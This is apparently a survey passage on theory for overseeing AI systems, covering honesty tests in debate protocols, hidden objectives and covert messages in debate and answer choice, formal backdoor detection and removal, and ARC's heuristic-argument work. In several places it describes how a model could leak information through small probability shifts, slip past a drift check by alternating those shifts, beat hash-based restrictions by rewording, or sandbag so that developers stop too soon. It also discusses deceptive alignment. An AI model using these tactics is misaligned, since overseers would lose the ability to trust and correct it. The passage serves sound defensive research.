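"Better than chance" could mean at least two things. A gap test compares how often a circuit flags correct runs with how often it flags incorrect ones. An improvement test checks whether a circuit can predict which answers are right more accurately than someone who trusts them all. For yes-or-no questions, such a circuit could be used to improve the model's answers by reversing the ones it predicts are wrong, so a model passes the improvement test if no small circuit can noticeably improve its answers.

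A third option is to have the model state probabilities that no small circuit can tell from the truth, like Bob's estimates in prover-estimator debate. With ε = 1%, the tests give these results:

| Model | Gap test | Improvement test | Stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing, claims certainty | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Guesses well and says how sure it is | Fails | Passes | Passes |
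| Knows everything, lies on 1% of questions | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Knows everything, always lies | Test can't be applied | Fails | Fails |

The good guesser fails the gap test because it can distinguish its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. Suppose 80% of questions are easy, and it gets 99% of the easy ones and 54% of the hard ones right. A circuit that queries it on whether each question is easy gets "yes" for 88% of its correct answers and 8% of its incorrect ones, a gap of 80 percentage points, even though the model gave its best answer every time. Reversing its answers to the hard questions would make them less accurate, so it passes the improvement test.

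The model that lies occasionally passes the last two tests because they measure averages, and correcting its lies improves its accuracy by only one percentage point. The gap test exposes it completely, provided the model answers truthfully when the circuit queries it in a neutral context. But the gap test doesn't work on a model that always lies, because there are no correct runs to compare against.

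A circuit that can call only the model itself may find nothing if the model also lies to the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let their circuits call any model in a given class, such as all models of a certain size, and an honest model in that class with the same knowledge would expose the lies. But a model that truly doesn't know the answers would then fail if another model of that size happened to know them.

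All three tests compare answers with the truth, not with what the model believes. A model that is always right passes even if it meant to deceive, as with the hole that someone had already fixed. UK AISI's remark that honesty is necessary for correctness therefore fits its own definition of honesty better than the everyday one.

### What a weaker target could save

UK AISI hopes that aiming for honesty instead of correctness would reduce the need for stable arguments and computing power. Suppose Alice's argument needs 99 independent steps and she is 99% sure of each. Her confidence in the conclusion should then be 0.99^99, or about 37%. She would need a more stable argument to establish that the conclusion is true, but she can answer honestly just by reporting 37%.

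The saving in computing power could be larger. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the accuracy Bob needs multiplies the size of his circuit by 4^12, or about 17 million. A theorem about honesty that required only a fixed accuracy would remove that factor, but nobody has proved one.

A guarantee of honesty would also be less useful than a guarantee of correctness, because the safety case needs an upper limit on mistakes. A model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions because it doesn't know the answers can be perfectly honest and still be wrong half the time.

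### Hidden objectives in a winning argument

A debater who gives a correct and honest answer still has to choose how to argue for it. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater can win with many pieces of true evidence, and can choose those that also suggest the bridge's maintenance was neglected, which nobody asked about.

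In this model, an agent has a task objective, such as winning the debate, and a latent objective. Among strategies whose average task score is at least a threshold γ, it chooses one that maximises its task score plus λ times its latent score, where λ is the weight it gives to the latent objective. This is dangerous when several strategies meet the threshold but serve the latent objective to different degrees.

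Holland and colleagues apply this to doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, where Alice states a probability for each step and a joint coin toss settles the step. Her latent objective is to reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact Q. She estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is true and subtracts it if Q is false.

They prove that if Δ is below 1/(2,400K), her chance of winning against an honest Bob stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the correct value. K, as before, measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. Larger shifts make Bob more likely to object. Over T steps, the debate reveals an amount of information about Q at least proportional to Δ²T, until little uncertainty is left. The proof assumes every step has a probability between 1% and 99%.

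For K = 1 and the largest safe shift, Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million steps. (The paper's discussion section gives the growth as ΔT, which would mean only 2,400 steps, but the proof supports Δ²T.) The protocol saves human labour only on computations of more than about 20 million steps, so any computation long enough to save labour is also long enough to leak Q.

An objection from Bob can immediately reveal whether Q is true, because the judge then sees one of Alice's exact probabilities. If her honest estimates are always multiples of 0.001 and she shifts them by 0.0004, a stated probability of 0.6124 means Q is true and 0.6116 means it is false.

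The practical danger is harder to assess. Q is a single bit, and a reader needs good estimates of the true probabilities to recover it from the coin tosses. Another copy of the model might have them, but a person probably wouldn't. Holland and colleagues also treat the whole transcript as visible to the judge, but in doubly-efficient debate the judge reads only the last line if Bob doesn't object. The leak therefore matters most when developers store transcripts that other models may read. A count of bits also doesn't measure persuasion, the worry in the bridge example. Alice wants to pass on a secret, so zero-knowledge proofs, which protect a prover who wants to keep one, don't solve the problem.

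Holland and colleagues address this by letting Bob object if Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. An honest Alice still wins a true case at least 60% of the time, but one who shifts every probability by 1/(150K√W) or more wins at most 1 time in 150. For K = 1, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest shift that was previously safe for Alice. But the judge must then estimate all 256 probabilities again, which takes about 11 billion human answers with the paper's constants.

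Alice can also evade the check by reversing the direction of her shift at every second step. The shifts then cancel out over the window, but a reader who knows the pattern can still recover Q. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the strategy they studied and doesn't make transcripts confidential.

### Choosing among equally good answers

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also list information hidden in subclaims as an open problem for prover-estimator debate. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) describes a more general version, the exploitable search problem. If many answers earn full reward, a model can choose among them to serve some other goal. With 1,000 equally good answers to each question, each choice can carry about 10 bits. Over 100 questions, the model could pass on about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, without giving a wrong answer.

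The main example is a model that gives sound research advice but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. A commenter objected that this is ordinary underperformance, because an opponent could point out the omission and people would then prefer the fuller answer. Cases are harder when people wouldn't recognise the harm even after a good explanation.

Pfau and Irving distinguish two hidden goals: maximising a secret reward and sending a covert message. They suggest that preventing covert messages would roughly prevent the pursuit of secret rewards too. But a rule that made the model always recommend library D would stop it from sending any message, and the recommendation might still serve a secret reward if D were the library with the security hole.

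Their proposed solution is to make the model choose at random, which they try to achieve with a game:

1. Bob secretly marks some possible answers as "evil".
2. Alice gives an answer. If Bob hasn't marked it, she wins.
3. If he has marked it, he wins if he can produce an unmarked answer that scores about as well. Otherwise she wins.

With four equally good libraries, Bob's best strategy is to leave a random one unmarked. If Alice always recommended D, he could leave only A unmarked and win every time, so her best strategy is to recommend each library a quarter of the time. A plan that needs ten particular choices in a row would then succeed about once in a million attempts.

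Pfau and Irving first aim only for half of the answers to be good. They argue that random choice achieves this if every bad answer has a good one near it with a similar reward, such as the same code without its subtle flaws. But this also depends on how many bad answers share the same good neighbour. If a program has ten places where a flaw could go, it has 1,023 flawed versions and one clean one. Removing the flaws from any flawed version gives the clean one, but a version chosen at random is still flawed 99.9% of the time.

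Another objection in the comments was that the game might make a well-behaved model give bad answers half the time. The reply was that most of Bob's possible markings have nothing to do with safety, and that a more realistic aim is to stop a model from pursuing one hidden goal across many answers. Keeping the total probability of harm low would require a much stronger assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

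Some existing training methods already encourage variety. GFlowNets, for example, aim to sample each answer in proportion to its reward. Pfau and Irving expect that training won't reach the exact optimum in most cases, and a model that falls short of it can increase its variety just by renaming variables in its code. They would therefore limit Bob to markings that a short prompt can describe, since no short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming. The game still fails if Bob shares Alice's hidden goal and helps her with exploration hacking.

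### Why hashing the text fails

Developers could in principle use a hash function to take the choice of answer away from the model. They would pick a random function that turns any text into k bits, and accept only answers for which all k bits are zero. About one in 2^k texts would pass.

If k is small, the model can get around the rule by rewording its answer. For k = 20, it needs about a million versions of the answer it wants, which it can get from 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit. Pfau and Irving estimate that k might have to be in the thousands to remove all the freedom in a few hundred lines of code. But when k is that large, even an honest model can't comply, because no efficient method finds a text with that many zero bits.

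UK AISI concludes that developers need to restrict the elements of an answer that matter. They could choose the library at random, for example, but someone would first have to realise that the choice matters. Developers might also estimate how much freedom a model has by tightening the restriction until its reward drops. A model could defeat this by underperforming early, so that developers stop too soon.

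UK AISI wants methods that force a model to randomise over every hidden objective it can access, but does not define exactly what this means. A definition would have to specify which differences between answers count. For example, if 990 of 1,000 good texts recommend D and ten recommend A, a uniform choice among texts recommends D 99% of the time. The definition would also have to specify when two answers are "near" each other, and cover players with limited computing power. Another approach would be to prove that a model does not use its freedom to choose among good answers.

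Experiments could start without a final definition. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for a simple benchmark that reveals exploitable search, and for a test in which one team tries to break the other's defences. Another possible experiment, from the discussion of Pfau and Irving's proposal, is to train a model to imitate code with vulnerabilities, then train it on the game and see whether the rate of vulnerabilities returns to normal.

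## Formal definitions of backdoors and heuristic arguments

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Because its effect almost never shows, it is harder to find than a vulnerability in code that the model has written. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical tax office that buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The developer has secretly built the model to approve a fraudulent return after a tiny change, such as a different abbreviation in the address. Finding the right change requires a secret key, so the developer can sell this service to tax evaders while the model performs well on ordinary returns.

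Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the model. Overseers may still be able to recognise a trigger when it arrives, or to clean a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor.

### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study how to recognise triggers. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, and they define defence as a game about a class F of yes-or-no functions:

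1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to tell which. The defender can read the function's full description.

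F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The game would be hopeless for the defender if the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input. The attacker could remove a backdoor instead of adding one, by choosing an f that outputs 1 only on x* and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with a second, unrelated input.

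With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "yes if the number is at least t", it is 1, because no such rule gives yes for 3 and no for 5. If the VC dimension is d, the lowest chance of losing that the defender can guarantee is proportional to dε, up to the 1/2 that comes from guessing.

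Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender labels 200,000 random inputs using the function it received, then predicts the answer to the suspicious input from those labels alone. At most 20% of such samples contain an input on which f and f* differ, so most predictions are based on clean labels. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and takes the majority prediction. If it differs from the function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. With this method, the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

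If ε is 0.1%, the attacker can win at least half the time by choosing 1,000 inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible and picking a random pattern for f. Reversing one answer produces another random pattern, which looks no more suspicious than the original.

Rarer backdoors are easier to catch in this game, because a function that differs from a normal one on very few inputs has to be strange. But the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters. If the VC dimension were 10 billion, the same 1.5% guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect at most one input in 10 trillion.

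### Is defence easier than learning?

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn F from random examples, the defender can use it instead, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, as Christiano and colleagues show with a class of functions whose outputs come from a random oracle. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f and the defender wins automatically. Under cryptographic assumptions, the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable.

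Decision trees are a more natural case. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time and gives its answer when it reaches a leaf. Suppose every tree in F has at most 1,000 leaves, inputs are uniformly random, and ε is one in 10 trillion. The defender only has to count the questions on the path to the answer and report a backdoor if there are more than 20:

- A random input follows a path of more than 20 questions at most 0.05% of the time, since each such leaf receives at most one input in 2^21.
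- Suppose x* follows a path of a questions in f and b questions in f*. Every input that agrees with x* on those questions also gets different answers from the two trees. These make up at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must be at least 44.
- Since a is almost always at most 20, b is almost always at least 24.

This check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once, and no learning algorithm is that fast. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they examine how the function computed its output.

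Nobody has yet found a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Decision trees don't settle the question, because it is unknown whether an efficient algorithm can learn them from random examples. Christiano and colleagues suggest Boolean formulas, which are hard to learn if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard. Thomas Read showed that looking for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs can miss a formula's backdoor trigger. His example is a formula with 50 inputs that is true if the last two are true, plus a backdoor that also makes it true if the first 49 are all true. Written plainly, the backdoor is a part of the formula that is true for only one input in 2^49, but Read rewrote the formula so that every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight.

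Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when it doesn't. They note that the analogy is flawed because a deceptive model's trigger need not be random. They also distrust learning-based defences against deceptive alignment, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. A mechanistic defence that found how the model recognises training would apply better to deceptive alignment, but few such defences exist.

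### Backdoors from poisoned data

An attacker who can only supply training data is weaker than the one in the game. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the model learns the rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of training examples. If training on 5,000 labelled examples installs the rule, a defender with that many labelled examples can repeat the training and recognise triggers about as well as the attacker's model does. Because training is itself a way of learning the rule, the attacker can't install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

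Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

The defender needs examples already identified as triggers, drawn from the attacker's distribution. An overseer who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have these examples. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

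### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a defence that cleans a model's answers without looking for a backdoor, which they compare to washing your hands to remove germs you can't see. The defence builds on a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but fails on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, we can pick a random u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three sums involve random numbers, so the answer is right about 61% of the time even if the program fails on x + y itself. The majority answer from 101 such attempts is wrong about 1% of the time.

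The same idea works for a model whose correct answers are nearly a linear function of its inputs. To answer a question x*, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line with x* and extrapolates linearly to x*. The attacker may have corrupted the answer at x*, but each of the two points looks like an ordinary random input, where the model is usually accurate. Repeating this and taking the median removes the occasional bad result. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, n, while learning the function from scratch takes on the order of n examples.

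However, this method amplifies small errors. Suppose the true values at distances 8 and 10 from x* are 26 and 30, so the value at x* is 10. If the model outputs 27 instead of 26, the defender computes 15 instead of 10. In general, errors can grow in proportion to n, and much faster if the correct answers follow a polynomial of higher degree.

For yes-or-no answers, Goldwasser and colleagues write the correct function as a weighted sum of products of inputs, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. The majority of x, y and z, for example, is (x + y + z − xyz)/2. Their method requires every nonzero weight to have an absolute value of at least some τ, which is 1/2 here. A very accurate model must give substantial weight to the same products as the correct function. The defender therefore uses the suspect model only to identify these products and estimates their weights from clean data, which makes the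 cleaned model almost independent of anything the attacker did.

The theorem applies only if the model errs on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is one in 576 for the majority of three. Since τ can't exceed 1, the theorem never applies to a model that errs on more than one input in 144. This excludes the tax model in the paper's opening example, which is right only 90% of the time.

All these removal results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that the correct answers have a known kind of structure. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because if the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the model on some inputs gives no information about the others, and cleaning the model takes at least as much work as training a new one. Nobody has shown that human judgment, or the correct answers to the questions people ask language models, have such a structure.

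| Work | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The input distribution and both functions, but not the trigger | The function's full description | Recognise the trigger |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | The model and the input in question | The model's answers and sometimes clean data | Get answers that barely depend on the attacker |
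| Kaneko | The input distribution and the trigger rule, but only through labels | The model, the training method and labelled triggers | Reconstruct the trigger rule |

### Presuming independence

Overseers may also want to know how often a model will fail, even if the failures are too rare to observe. A heuristic argument could give them an estimate that a machine can check, but unlike a proof, the estimate can be overturned by further information.

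The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a program that classifies an output as catastrophic only if the output meets three conditions, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has probability 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the rate of catastrophes directly would take about 10^18.

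If someone then discovers that half of the outputs that meet the first condition also meet the second, the estimate rises by a factor of 500,000, to 5 × 10^−13. The estimate is not an upper bound, because the presumption of independence holds only until someone finds a reason to drop it. The estimate can be far too low if training has created a dependence that is hidden from overseers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2^30 that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen numbers do. Sampling gives an estimate of 60%, while a mechanistic estimate uses the 100 known answers but assumes 50% for the rest, because nothing about prime factors suggests a different figure. This heuristic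 is a good one here, since mathematicians have proved that the share approaches half as the range grows, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that it differs from half by little more than it would for coin tosses.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

This way of reasoning assumes that surprising facts have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that if an outrageous coincidence seems to happen in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

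Eric Neyman turned the principle into an exact statement in 2025, in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Let C be a reversible circuit, meaning one whose gates all have inverses, that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

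- for every C with property P(C), V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no such π.

When n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about 10^−445. Some circuits have the property that none do for a clear reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has some structure that can be described in a short string.

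Neyman first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle that version without any explanation, by trying a few random inputs. Sampling doesn't help with the final version because, for n = 100, only about one in 2^100 of the relevant inputs to a typical circuit gives an output ending in 100 zeros.

A slightly weaker wording applies the 99% only to random circuits without the property. Hilton accepts either wording, because it is very likely that random circuits almost never have the property. If they often did, their having it would be no coincidence, and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies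 arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

No proof or refutation of the conjecture seems to have appeared by early December 2026. UK AISI lists proving it as an open problem, but Neyman suspects that if it is true, mathematicians can neither prove nor refute it from the standard axioms. A proof would have to show that no circuit has the property purely by chance. Even without a proof, researchers might find a verifier that probably works. Neyman notes that a refutation could show that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying one.

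For oversight, V would be a step towards a proof checker for heuristic arguments. A trained network also has a surprising property, which is that it makes far fewer errors than a random one. ARC hopes to write down the reason for this in a form that an algorithm can use, even if people don't understand it, to estimate rare failures or notice when a good result has an abnormal cause.

Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation may be infeasible. Its soundness condition is also much weaker than those of the debate protocols. A circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n has the property with probability about 37%. If nothing else distinguishes the circuits that have it, V must accept all circuits of this form, including the 63% or so that lack the property. The 99% clause allows these errors because such circuits are rare among random ones, but a dishonest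 prover could choose one deliberately.

### Estimates with proofs

The definitions of backdoor defence have yielded the most theorems of any in this section, including guarantees and impossibility results. Like ρ-stability in debate, the product dε expresses an informal concern as a quantity with matching upper and lower bounds. The no-coincidence conjecture is precisely stated but remains open, and "mechanistic" still has no formal definition.

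ARC has nevertheless proved theorems about heuristic estimates by comparing them with sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple layered networks with random weights. Its method calculates the averages of each layer's values, the correlations between pairs, and more complex dependences up to a chosen order, without running any inputs through the network. It treats most of the rest as zero. For example, a common type of unit replaces negative numbers with 0. If its input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 0.40, which can be calculated without sampling.

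For networks of fixed depth and width n, sampling needs on the order of n²/ε² steps to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues' best method needs on the order of n/ε² if ε is small enough. The theorem assumes polynomial units, but in experiments at width 256 with the common units just described, the method was sometimes over 100 times more efficient than sampling. Its advantage grew as the events in question became rarer.

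These networks have random weights, whereas overseers care about the structure that training creates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem about explaining such structure. Cryptographic obfuscation could make a finished network unreadable, so ARC plans to record structure as it forms during training. In 2023, Filan described the hope that formalising heuristic reasoning would lead to a mathematical definition of anomalies inside a network. ARC later wrote that nobody had turned that hope into a well-defined conjecture.

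### Small circuits over heuristic functions

Overseers might understand how the main parts of a network fit together without understanding the parts themselves. Suppose a model that reviews contracts has 20 simple gates, which combine the outputs of ten opaque components. One component might judge whether a notice period is unusual, and another might react to signs that the model is being tested. UK AISI proposes to model such a network as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions. UK AISI's definition of honesty already uses small circuits that call a model.

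Most encryption techniques need large circuits, so 20 gates may be too few to hide a trigger cryptographically. UK AISI asks whether known results on how hard it is to detect backdoors would change under this assumption.

If each gate applies one of 16 rules to two of at most 30 signals, there are fewer than 2^277 possible circuits. A class with that many functions has VC dimension at most 276, whatever the ten components compute. The theorem about VC dimension then implies that a defender with unlimited computing time wins more than 99% of games, provided the attacker can change only the gates and the backdoor affects at most one input in a million. The theorem does not show whether an efficient defender could do as well.

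An attacker who can also change the components could hide the cryptography in them, so a useful theorem would have to restrict what the components can be. Kaneko's result suggests one possible restriction, which is to allow only components that learned their behaviour entirely from labelled data, since these can't contain a trigger rule that is too hard to learn.

UK AISI also wants to know whether this model would let overseers identify in advance the situations in which an AI system would behave maliciously. It asks for a version of the model in which this is possible but not trivial.
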